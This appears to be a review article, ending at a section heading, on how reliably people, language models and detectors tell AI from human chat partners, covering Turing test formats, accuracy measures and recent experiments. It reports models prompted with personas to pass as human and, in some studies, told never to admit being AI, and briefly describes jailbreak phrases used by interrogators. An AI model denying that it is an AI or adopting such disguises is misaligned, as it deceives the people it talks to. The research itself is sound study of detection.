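# How reliably people and AI models can tell AI from human conversation partners

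## What is being judged and how accuracy is measured

Telling a human from an AI in a text conversation means deciding, from the typed words alone, whether the other party is a person or a computer program. For example, someone selling a bicycle online may want to know which one a prospective buyer is after ten minutes of exchanging messages. The seller can ask the buyer questions, reread the buyer's messages, ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT to judge the conversation, or run it through a detector, which is a program built to classify text as human or AI. If the buyer is an AI whose developer watermarks its output, a test that uses the developer's key may detect the watermark, a statistical pattern that the software adds as it generates the text.

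The AI is usually a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by choosing one token after another. After this initial training, developers train it further on example dialogues and on preferences between answers, so that it replies to messages as an assistant.

The judge is the person, language model or detector that decides whether the hidden party is a human or an AI. The hidden party is the witness, and a judge who can question the witness is an interrogator.

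### Turing's game and the formats that came from it

The word "witnesses" comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, so the standard for comparison was the error rate in the original man-and-woman game. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

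Scholars disagree about how literally to take Turing's description of the game. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford pointed out that Turing never says the interrogator switches from looking for a woman to looking for a human, although nearly everyone reads the game that way. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Gonçalves treats the game as a thought experiment whose several variants answered particular critics, and considers it a mistake to search the paper for a laboratory protocol. Turing did mention, though, that one could use a number of interrogators and compile statistics. Similarly, Kabbach's *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) interprets the "average interrogator" as the mean of many people's judgments. Modern experiments also combine the judgments of many people. Whether success in the game shows intelligence is a separate and much older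 argument, and the error rates are worth knowing whichever side is right.

Experimenters mostly use four formats. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one AI and picks the human. The other two formats have no live questioning. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, call them the displaced test, in which a person reads the transcript of someone else's interrogation, and the inverted test, in which a machine does the judging. They trace the inverted test to a 1996 proposal by Watt. Someone reading a transcript cannot follow up on a suspicious answer. Some studies provide even less material, only a pair of short written answers, one by a human and one by an AI.

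### Why the format changes the result

In a three-party test, the interrogator compares two witnesses directly and only has to decide which seems more human, whereas in a two-party test they have to judge a single witness against their own idea of how humans chat. The three-party format also fixes the base rate, the share of AI among all the cases, at one half. The interrogator knows this, so even one inclined to trust strangers cannot call both witnesses human.

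In a three-party test, the AI's score depends partly on the human it is compared with, who may be dull, evasive or slow to type. Jones and Bergen (2024) chose the two-party version for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* partly to avoid this influence.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, used both kinds of test on the same small language model, which had a persona prompt (instructions to write as a particular kind of person). In a single chat, 18 of 41 people (44%) recognised it as AI. When a human was chatting in a second window, 22 of 31 (71%) did. The difference can't be attributed to the second window alone, because those interrogators also had five minutes instead of two, could earn a bonus for a right answer and had to pass a short quiz first. In the single-chat test, the partner was always the AI, so there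 is no way to tell how often these people would have mistaken a human for a machine, and a participant who answered "AI" out of habit would have had a perfect score.

Fatigue and bonuses don't affect an automated detector, so it allows a cleaner comparison between judging one dialogue and choosing between two. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) ran the commercial detector GPTZero on the witnesses' words in transcripts from a three-party experiment. GPTZero was right 77% of the time when it classified one dialogue at a time, and 89% of the time when it had to choose between the two dialogues in a pair.

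### The measures

Suppose two judges each hold 200 two-party conversations, 100 with AI witnesses and 100 with humans. The counts in the first two rows are invented, and everything below is calculated from them.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AI witnesses called AI (of 100) | 55 | 12 |
| Human witnesses called AI (of 100) | 45 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Detection rate | 55% | 12% |
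| False-positive rate | 45% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | 1.61 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and both judges got 110 of 200 right. The detection rate is the share of AI witnesses that the judge flags as AI, and the false-positive rate is the share of human witnesses that the judge flags as AI. The judges differ greatly on these two rates. Judge A flags about half of all witnesses as AI. Judge B calls 186 of the 200 human, so it misses most of the AI witnesses but rarely flags a human.

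The two judges are equally accurate only because half the witnesses are human and half are AI. If 90% were human and each judge's two rates stayed the same, Judge A would still be right 55% of the time, but Judge B would be right about 89% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate, which also affects how far anyone should trust a single verdict.

Sensitivity and response bias come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model judgments. In this model, each witness falls somewhere on the judge's internal scale of how AI-like they seem. AI witnesses form one bell curve on this scale and human witnesses form another, and the two overlap. The judge answers "AI" when a witness falls above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias is the judge's tendency to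 favour one answer regardless of the evidence, and c measures it as the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks.

Neither curve is visible, but the two rates are enough to estimate both numbers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people with human and AI teammates, uses the standard formula for sensitivity:

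d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2. For Judge B this gives −1.17 − (−2.05) = 0.88. The bias is the negative half-sum of the same two values, as Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, compute it:

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

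A positive c here means the judge leans towards answering "human". Judge B is the better of the two at telling AI from human partners, but B's cut-off is so high that this ability barely shows in the accuracy score.

These estimates are sensitive to small changes when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. If Judge B made three false accusations instead of two, d' would fall from 0.88 to 0.71. With no false accusations, the formula gives infinity, so researchers apply a small correction when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%. The study of teammates let people answer "not sure" and left those answers out of the calculation, so its d' describes only the cases in which people gave a definite answer.

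Sensitivity (d') can fall below zero when a judge detects a real difference between human and AI texts but reads it backwards, finding the human texts more AI-like than the AI ones. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that a bias towards answering "human" cannot cause this, because it moves the cut-off for all texts alike.

The main measure in a three-party test is the AI win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the AI as the human. If that happens in 45 games of 100, the AI win rate is 45% and accuracy is 55%. Guessing would give about 50% for both. Interrogators who pick the AI 70% of the time are not guessing either, since they are telling the two apart but labeling them wrongly. The AI win rate is easy to confuse with the "pass rate" that two-party studies report, which is the share of witnesses of one kind whom interrogators call human. Judge B would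 give AI witnesses a pass rate of 88%, which is high but still below the 98% for humans.

Detectors usually produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the common measure of how well those scores separate AI from human texts is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a more AI-like score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three AI texts the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three human texts 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The AI text has the higher score in seven of the nine possible AI-human pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many people would be wrongly accused at a given cut-off.

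In a three-party test, a detector also compares two scores and picks the more human one, which explains most of GPTZero's improvement. Under the bell-curve model, an unbiased judge who is right about 77% of the time on single cases has a d' of about 1.5 and would be right on about 86% of pairs. The observed figure was 89%. The remaining three points could come from a cut-off that did not suit these dialogues, since comparing two scores does not require a cut-off.

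### Why "no better than chance" is hard to establish

Headlines about these tests tend to rest on a failure to find a difference. This is weak evidence, because the experimenters may not have looked hard enough or may have looked in the wrong way. Hayes and Ford recalled that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing.

Accuracy is hard to measure partly because a precise estimate requires many games. If an interrogator's true accuracy is p, the result over n independent games has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 100 this is 0.05, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 percentage points, each way. An experiment with 50 right answers in 100 games is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from 40% to 60%. Halving this margin takes four times as many games, so it is about 5 points with 400 games and 1 point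 with nearly 10,000. Games by the same interrogator are not fully independent, which widens the margin further. Jones and Bergen had about 100 games per type of witness, and their interval for the pass rate of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, ran from 44% to 63%.

Their result also shows why 50% is an unreliable benchmark in a two-party test. Some authors had turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark of 30%, which Jones and Bergen call arbitrary. They prefer 50%, as the rate at which interrogators do no better than chance. But interrogators who could not tell the difference would call AI and human witnesses human equally often, at 50% or at any other rate. In this study, they judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Under the formula above, a detection rate of 46% and a false-positive rate of 33% give a d' of about 0.34, which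 is poor discrimination but better than none.

A better procedure is an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any difference is small. Before the experiment, the researcher sets a margin below which a difference counts as practically irrelevant, and then tests whether the data rule out a difference at least that large (*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, 2026). *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a program that imitates novice programmers. The 71 participants judged records of coding sessions, not chats, and 52.8% of their 852 judgments were right. Their d' was 0.15, the margin was 0.3, and the test supported equivalence (p = 0.038). An unbiased judge with a d' of 0.3 would be right about 56% of the time, so the participants' true ability was probably below that level, though the result does not show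 that they had none.

The other common safeguard is to include a witness that ought to fail, such as ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that replies by matching keywords and filling in templates. If interrogators cannot spot even ELIZA, they may be guessing, or so ready to believe a witness is human that their verdicts on better systems carry no information. Jones and Bergen decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass only if its pass rate was not below chance and ELIZA's was below chance. ELIZA's pass rate was 22%, with an interval from 15% to 31%, so the experiment could detect a bad imitation.

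Using ELIZA as a control could expose a very bad test, but ELIZA differs so much from a person that detecting it is little evidence that the same interrogators, in the same number of games, would notice something subtle. In a later three-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, interrogators identified ELIZA 76% of the time. Rahimov and colleagues think this is far too low and take it as a sign of a problem with the set-up, which had neither a bonus for correct answers nor a quiz to check that people understood their task. A control that works for one judge can also fail for another. On Hager and colleagues' transcripts, the language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time, while GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns typical of modern language models, identified it 59% of the time.

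### What "indistinguishable" refers to

Whether an AI system is indistinguishable from a human depends on the witness, the judge and the setting together, including details as small as the wording of the question. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people saw a human answer and an answer by OpenAI's GPT-5 side by side. Those told to find the AI answer had a d' of 0.77, while those told to find the human answer had a d' of 0.27, even though the two tasks are logically the same when there are only two answers.

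Zhao and colleagues separate two reasons why a judge might fail. The texts may contain no source information, meaning no measurable differences that reveal who wrote them, in which case no judge could succeed. Or the readout may be poor, meaning that the judge misses the information or uses it wrongly. An ordinary Turing test gives the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires trying another judge on the same texts. If a second person, a language model or a simple count of typos and punctuation marks can sort the texts, the information was there and the first judge didn't use it properly. If every judge has failed, the question stays open, because a better one might succeed.

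## How well people identify AI by questioning it in live chat

In experiments since 2023, people have mostly done little better than guessing when trying to identify language models instructed to pass as human, and against some models they have done much worse. Yet live questioning ought to give a person the best chance of telling an AI from a human, because the interrogator can change the subject, press for a straight answer or send something absurd to see the response.

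### The first large tests

The largest live-chat test was *Human or Not*, an online game that Jannai and colleagues launched in 2023. Over 1.5 million people played it, with more than 10 million chats in the first month. The two partners wrote in strict turns for two minutes, with limits on message length and writing time, and the player then said whether the partner was a human or a bot (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*). Two minutes leaves time for very few questions. The bots were language models with persona prompts. Players answered correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a bot, so they leaned a little towards answering "human".

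Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, tried many prompts for GPT-4 in a public online test. Interrogators judged the most successful version to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA. They reused that prompt, with small changes, in their 2024 controlled experiment, where they randomly assigned 500 online workers to five groups. One group served as human witnesses, and each person in the other four questioned one witness for five minutes.

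In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, the older GPT-3.5 50% of the time, and real people 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen think interrogators misjudged real people a third of the time because expectations of AI have risen. When chatbots were poor, fluent writing was enough to identify a person, but people who expect a capable AI have reason to doubt anyone they chat with.

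### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) used the three-party format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In earlier three-party tests with older models, people spotted the AI more than 90% of the time. An early version of the new study circulated in 2025, and the version the journal PNAS published in May 2026 adds an experiment with longer conversations.

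For the main experiments, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two chats side by side on a split screen for at most five minutes. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side. Interrogators did not learn after a round whether they had been right. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained for analysis.

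The AI witnesses were ELIZA and three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B). Each language model was told in its prompt that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also contained the instructions given to human participants, some recent news, and facts the participants would have in common, such as their pay or course timetable. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had a persona prompt describing a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

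The table gives the AI win rate for each witness, with the number of games in brackets.

| AI witness | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) |
| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) |

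With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall, and its win rate was significantly above 50% in both populations. Interrogators therefore mistook the AI for the human more often than they would have by guessing. This may be because GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a human chat partner better than the actual humans did. The human witnesses were given no persona, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

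The result for LLaMa is less clear. Online workers picked it over the human witness more than half the time, but students did so in only 45% of 108 games, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 55%. Students may have been guessing, or they may have been able to pick the human nearly two times in three. Even a true win rate of 50% would not mean that they were guessing in every game, because an AI could regularly beat dull human witnesses and lose to lively ones.

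The transcripts that Hager and colleagues later gave to language models to judge, 557 pairs in all, come from these games.

### How much depends on the persona

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games overall and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either population. Adding the persona cut interrogators' accuracy against GPT-4.5 from 64% to 27%, and against LLaMa from 62% to 44%. Jones and Bergen also mention that in a two-party test, interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time, although without one it won about a fifth of its three-party games. Both the prompt and the format differ between those two figures, so the persona may account for only part of the gap.

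The researchers chose this persona and the two models after a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate how good the winner is, but the win rates in the table come from new games that participants played after the choice. The GPT-4 prompt from the public test also did no worse in the later experiment, with a win rate of 54% compared with 49.7% at first.

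The 73% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what this persona achieves, but it describes an AI that has been deliberately disguised. That makes it more relevant to a fraudster posing as a bicycle buyer, who could also try several personas and keep the one that works, than to a shop's customer service bot, which probably has no human character to play. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt models to be indistinguishable from humans. Bergen adds that the models seem better at appearing human than at working out how to do so.

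### Longer conversations

To test whether five minutes was too short to expose an AI, Jones and Bergen repeated the three-party test with 205 new online workers and made every game last the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the pair used GPT-5 with the same persona. The median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22.

Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its 150 games, LLaMa with the persona in 56% of 151, and ELIZA in 17% of 95. After a correction for multiple tests, GPT-5's rate was only just significantly above chance, and LLaMa's was not significantly above chance.

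It is harder to tell whether the extra ten minutes helped. Both the model and the time limit changed between GPT-4.5, which had a 76% win rate with online workers in five minutes, and GPT-5, which had a much lower 59%. LLaMa is a better comparison because the model, the persona and the type of participant stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 2, so the longer conversations may have helped considerably or not at all. ELIZA's win rate fell by a similar amount.

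Evidence from within the games on whether longer conversations help is also mixed. In the five-minute experiments, interrogators did better against LLaMa in longer games but worse against ELIZA, perhaps because those who recognised it ended the game early. In the 15-minute games, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Jones and Bergen propose tests of an hour or several hours, which would be closer to frauds in which someone builds trust over a long time.

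### What interrogators asked

In 61% of the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games. In 13% they tested whether the witness was aware of its situation, such as the weather or the look of the game's interface, and in 12% they tested knowledge and reasoning. Many games fell into more than one of these categories.

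Across all 1,023 games, which included both strong and weak AI witnesses, interrogators were right 53% of the time. They did best when they said something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a phrase meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. A typical one is an order to ignore everything the model has been told before. Few interrogators tried either approach. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least successful. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so these answers may be easy to imitate.

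Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many could only say that one witness felt right. Verdicts were more accurate when they were based on how a witness handled questions, such as whether it kept turning them back on the interrogator. Ignorance was also a useful sign, and some interrogators correctly chose a witness as the human because it did not know something "that any AI should know".

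Other cues were less dependable. Jones and Bergen quote two interrogators from their 2024 experiment who were 100% confident but wrong. One decided that GPT-4 was human because it had taken a while to look up Addis Ababa, and the other decided that a real person was an AI, partly because of slow replies. The software in these experiments delayed the AI's messages according to their length, so slow replies did not indicate a human. The persona prompts also gave the AI slang and an informal tone, which interrogators often cited as reasons for believing a witness was human.

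### Why a successful question may not be a good question

The accuracy figures show which questions people asked when they judged correctly, but not whether those questions helped. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for all interrogators. But people tend to make this accusation when they are already suspicious, so their higher accuracy may come from something they noticed earlier.

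Skill is another possible explanation. An interrogator who knows what a jailbreak is may also be better at noticing an odd reply, and might have done just as well with ordinary questions. Differences between students and online workers show how this could mislead. According to the win rates in the table, students were right in 61% of their games and online workers in 47%. Students also asked more questions about logic and maths. If these questions were useless, and students asked them in 90 games and workers in 30 (both invented counts), interrogators would still have been right in 57% of the games with such a question and 53% of the games without one, because students played a larger share of the games with such a question.

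The results for each type of question also vary between experiments. In 2024, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, well above average, but in the three-party games these questions were among the least effective. Both the models and the format had changed by then. ELIZA, which cannot give a sensible account of an experience, made up a third of the AI witnesses in 2024 but appeared in only about an eighth of the three-party games. Logic and maths questions also worked well in 2024, with 78% accuracy, but newer models may be able to do sums that earlier ones could not.

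To test a particular question properly, researchers would tell randomly chosen interrogators to use it, then compare their results with those of the other interrogators. Jones and Bergen recommended this in 2024, and in 2026 they still listed teaching people the more successful strategies as future work.

Until someone runs such a test, a person who has to question a stranger can only go by the correlations. These suggest that an unexpected or nonsensical message is more useful than more small talk, and that it helps to notice whether the partner addresses a question or avoids it. A partner who plainly does not know something is slightly more likely to be human. Feelings, the weather, typos and the speed of replies deserve little weight. A real person may find nonsense messages rude and leave, which the paid witnesses in these experiments had less reason to do.

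### Asking whether the other party is an AI

Asking a chat partner outright whether it is an AI is of little use in a Turing test, because the AI has instructions to convince the interrogator that it is human. The question can work outside the laboratory, where a chatbot may have no such instructions.

*RealityTest* (2026) measured how often 17 text models disclosed that they were AI when someone asked them directly. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 92% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 52%, while Google's models had some of the lowest rates. Newer or larger models did not always disclose more often, since Opus 4.6 is both newer and larger than Haiku 4.5. The language of the question had little effect, but the scenario affected the rates even when the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot) contained nothing about disclosure.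 Each test consisted of one question and one answer, so the rates do not show what happens if the person asks again.

An admission of being an AI is very strong evidence, because few humans claim to be one except as a joke. Any other answer is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often the model admits to being an AI. Suppose the bicycle seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to be a human who would never claim to be an AI or a model that admits it 66% of the time. If the seller asks and gets no admission, the chance that the buyer is an AI falls from 50% to about 25%. For a model that admits it 92% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%, and for one that never admits it, the chance stays at 50%. In practice, the seller does not know which model the buyer might be or what instructions it has.

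*Disclosure By Design* (2026) tests how a model's instructions affect whether it admits to being an AI when asked. In the simplest condition, the researchers tell the model only that it is a 20-year-old woman called Jane. In a stricter one, they also tell it not to admit to being an AI under any circumstances. Some versions add about 200 words on the character's personality and way of speaking, to see whether a more detailed persona makes the model more likely to hide what it is. The researchers grade each answer as admitting to being an AI, claiming to be human, or ambiguous. This distinction is also useful to someone asking the question in real life, because a joke or a change of subject is not a denial, and the person can ask again.

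### What shared knowledge adds

Students were more accurate than online workers against all six AI witnesses, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest this is partly because students belong to the same community as their human witnesses and can ask about things an outsider would not know. For example, a student can ask about the latest slang or a good place for lunch on campus and expect the human witness to know the answer.

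The experiment did not directly test whether campus knowledge explains the students' advantage, and some of the results fit that explanation poorly. Students did better than workers with all but one of the strategies, and their lead was largest when they asked about logic and maths or current events, not when they used campus knowledge. They were also about 18 years younger on average, so they may have been better at judging an AI that was pretending to be a young person. The AI also had some of the same local information, because its prompt included the psychology department's current classes. Despite their advantage, students picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

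A local question is therefore most useful if the answer is neither on the internet nor likely to be in the AI's instructions. A buyer who claims to live nearby should know which end of the high street is closed for roadworks this week. The street's name is a weaker test because a language model may well know it.

### Recognising a particular person

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the background that friends and relatives share helps them detect an AI imitating one of them. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats with two partners called X and Y. One is the interrogator's friend, who writes as usual, and the other is an impersonator who tries to sound like that friend. The interrogator has at most ten minutes to decide which is the real friend. All three must discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.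 The rules forbid personal questions that would immediately reveal the answer, such as one about last year's birthday present.

Ten groups of three people who knew each other well first played the game without AI and with money at stake. After ten minutes of chat about topics such as elephants and runaway trains, interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 73%). There was no clear sign that they could recognise a friend from these chats.

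For the second study, the team built an AI to imitate the lead author, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that has since been withdrawn. He supplied an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations, the results of a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and added them to the prompt. The interrogators were 20 of the author's friends, all men, who had known him for two to thirteen years. They did not know that an AI would be taking part.

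In 10 rounds, the AI took the author's place while one of his friends tried to impersonate him. Interrogators chose the AI over the friend in 7 of them. In another 20 rounds, the AI impersonated the author, who played as himself. Interrogators chose the author in 13 of them.

Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. If friends could pick the author 65% of the time, the experiment would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The comparison was also uneven, because the author had to answer two chats at once while a separate copy of the AI handled each one. All the interrogators had already seen some of the AI's messages in the first round.

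At the end, the researchers asked whether any of the players might have been an AI, and 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. The question itself may have suggested the idea, and there is no comparable figure for all-human rounds, so this is not a detection rate.

The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. The AI imitated the author's style but overdid it, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times in the same format. It ignored an insult that the author would have answered. One friend recognised the real author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI had access to the same exchange but did not take up the subject.

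Only someone who knows the person can spot these signs. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a similar study, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations of one volunteer failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. The game tests whether people can recognise a friend's manner of writing. Someone who gets a suspicious message from a "friend" can also ask questions that the game's rules forbid, such as one about a birthday present, and the results give little evidence of how well people would do with such questions.

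### Would better judges do better?

The interrogators in these experiments were mostly untrained students and online workers, and the evidence is inconsistent on whether knowledge or practice would help. In the 2023 public test, Jones and Bergen found that people were more accurate if they knew more about language models or had played more games. In the 2024 experiment, knowledge of language models made no difference, but younger interrogators did better than older ones. In the five-minute three-party games, the number of games played was related to accuracy among online workers but not among students, and neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy in either group. The 15-minute games showed no effect of knowledge, chatbot use or age.

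All of this evidence is self-reported. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has practice at getting answers from it, which is a different skill from recognizing one that is posing as a human. The three-party experiments didn't tell participants which verdicts were wrong, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes, and didn't reward accuracy. Rahimov and colleagues did offer a reward for accuracy, and their interrogators identified the AI more often, but it was a small model.

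Di Maio and colleagues tested people with more technical knowledge in a study published in March 2026. Of the 17 people, 13 had a background in computing. The researchers put them all into three-minute chats with 19 AI participants, in groups of four, and asked everyone to name the humans in the group. The models were fairly small ones that anyone can download. They were not very well disguised, since their messages were more than three times as long as the humans' and had about half as many spelling mistakes.

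The paper reports that humans were 72% accurate, which it defines as the share of answers that named every human and no AI. Random guessing would produce such an answer only one time in eight, so 72% would be impressive. However, only half of the participants whom people labelled human were human. If the 72% instead counts verdicts on individual participants, it is not impressive, because judges would have scored just as well by calling everyone an AI. That would have corrected their wrong "human" labels but made an equal number of right ones wrong.

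None of these experiments recruited specialists in AI or psychology as interrogators, and none used a model released in 2026. The strongest model questioned was GPT-5, released in August 2025. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from AI. They also suggest paying interrogators for right answers and letting them practise with feedback.

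## How well people identify AI by reading alone

People read text that an AI may have written more often than they get to question its writer. Someone reading a forum thread, product review or forwarded chat can't follow up on an odd answer or see how fast it arrived, but can take as much time as they like. In experiments, most readers do little better than guessing, although a few carefully selected people have almost always identified correctly whether AI wrote a magazine or newspaper article.

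### Reading other people's conversations

Rathi and colleagues tried to measure how much worse people are at identifying AI when they cannot ask questions. They took 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 public test, half with human witnesses and half with AI witnesses, and had 109 students each read 50 and judge whether each witness was human. The readers were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the interrogators who had held the conversations.

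The readers did about as well as the interrogators on real people and on ELIZA, which they recognised 85% of the time. The two groups differed in how well they judged the language models. Readers judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time, but real people only 58% of the time. That gives a sensitivity (d') of about −0.57, which means the readers noticed a real difference between the two but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

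Part of the gap may come from who the judges were. The interrogators had found the game through social media, whereas the readers were students who earned course credit for working through 50 transcripts. Readers also did worse on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suspect that interrogators ended a conversation early when something gave the witness away, which would leave the best clues in the short transcripts.

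*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, September 2025 manuscript) studied ordinary conversations instead of interrogations. Its experiments, which also cover vision, include 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests in total. In the conversation task, two partners exchanged 24 messages about an everyday topic such as food, films or politics. Each pair was two humans, two AIs or one of each, and the humans did not know whether their partner was human or AI. Another 504 people then read all or part of a conversation and labelled each speaker as human or machine.

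These readers recognised human speakers 66% of the time and AI speakers 47% of the time. Both rates are within a point of those in Jones and Bergen's 2024 live experiment with GPT-4, and give the same d' of about 0.34. The match is probably a coincidence, because many of the AI speakers here were weaker models from before ChatGPT, such as Meta's BlenderBot 3 and versions of GPT-3, and nobody was trying to expose them as AI. The conversations contained clues that readers missed, since a simple classifier that saw only one sentence at a time recognised 67% of the AI sentences and 65% of the human ones.

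The study's other two language tasks used much shorter texts. When readers saw a photograph with a one-sentence caption, they recognised 67% of human captions and 46% of AI captions, almost the same as for whole conversations. When they saw a cue word and a one-word association, such as "memorable" and "delightful", the rates were 58% and 47%. Readers therefore told AI from human text slightly better with a sentence than with a single word, but reading a whole conversation apparently didn't improve their judgments further. The comparison is rough because different models wrote the captions and the conversations.

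Readers saw between 3 and 24 messages, and were slightly better at recognising both humans and AIs when they saw more. This is better evidence than the opposite result from Rathi and colleagues, because here the researchers chose where to cut each conversation and a suspicious interrogator could not end it. In another set of conversations with up to 48 messages, newer models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 often passed as human, but less often in the longest conversations.

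Readers also did better when a human and an AI were in the same conversation, recognising 68% of the humans and 56% of the AIs (62% on average). When the speakers were both human or both AIs, readers recognised 64% of the humans and 43% of the AIs (about 54% on average). (One sentence in the manuscript says that AIs were easier to recognise when talking to each other, but these percentages show the opposite.) The advantage of direct comparison, known from three-party tests, therefore seems to extend to people who only read the conversation.

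### A live test with perfect scores

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test on a mobile phone app, and its judges identified the human and the AI correctly every time. This is weak evidence that live questioning makes a large difference, because there were only ten conversations, with an average of 2.5 exchanges each. In three of them, the human pretended to be an AI while the AI tried to show that it was one. If judges got the other seven right, the 95% interval for their accuracy in those seven still extends down to 59%.

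The AI in that test was GPT-3.5, which sometimes said it was an AI when asked a personal or unsafe question. Differences in the length and timing of the answers may also have given it away. The researchers therefore ran another 188 trials with 28 people and a version of LLaMA 3 without its safeguards, and the judges no longer had perfect scores. They did better in longer conversations, up to the limit of eight exchanges. The results of this second test are much closer to Jones and Bergen's live results, which suggests that the way GPT-3.5 responded explains much of the perfect score.

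### Imitation and ability

A model that performs better on standard tests is not necessarily harder to recognise as AI. Zhang and colleagues examined this with image captions, which researchers can score automatically by comparing their wording with captions that people wrote. The captioning model GIT scored higher than BLIP, but readers more often mistook BLIP's captions for human ones. Other pairs of models had quite different scores but were about equally easy to recognise. In the conversations, BlenderBot passed as human slightly more often than ChatGPT-3.5.

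The evidence on standard scores covers only a few models and one task, so it can't show how ability and imitation are related in general. A weak relationship would make sense, though, because the scores measure how correctly a model describes a picture, and a correct description may be one no person would bother to write.

### News, advice and moral arguments

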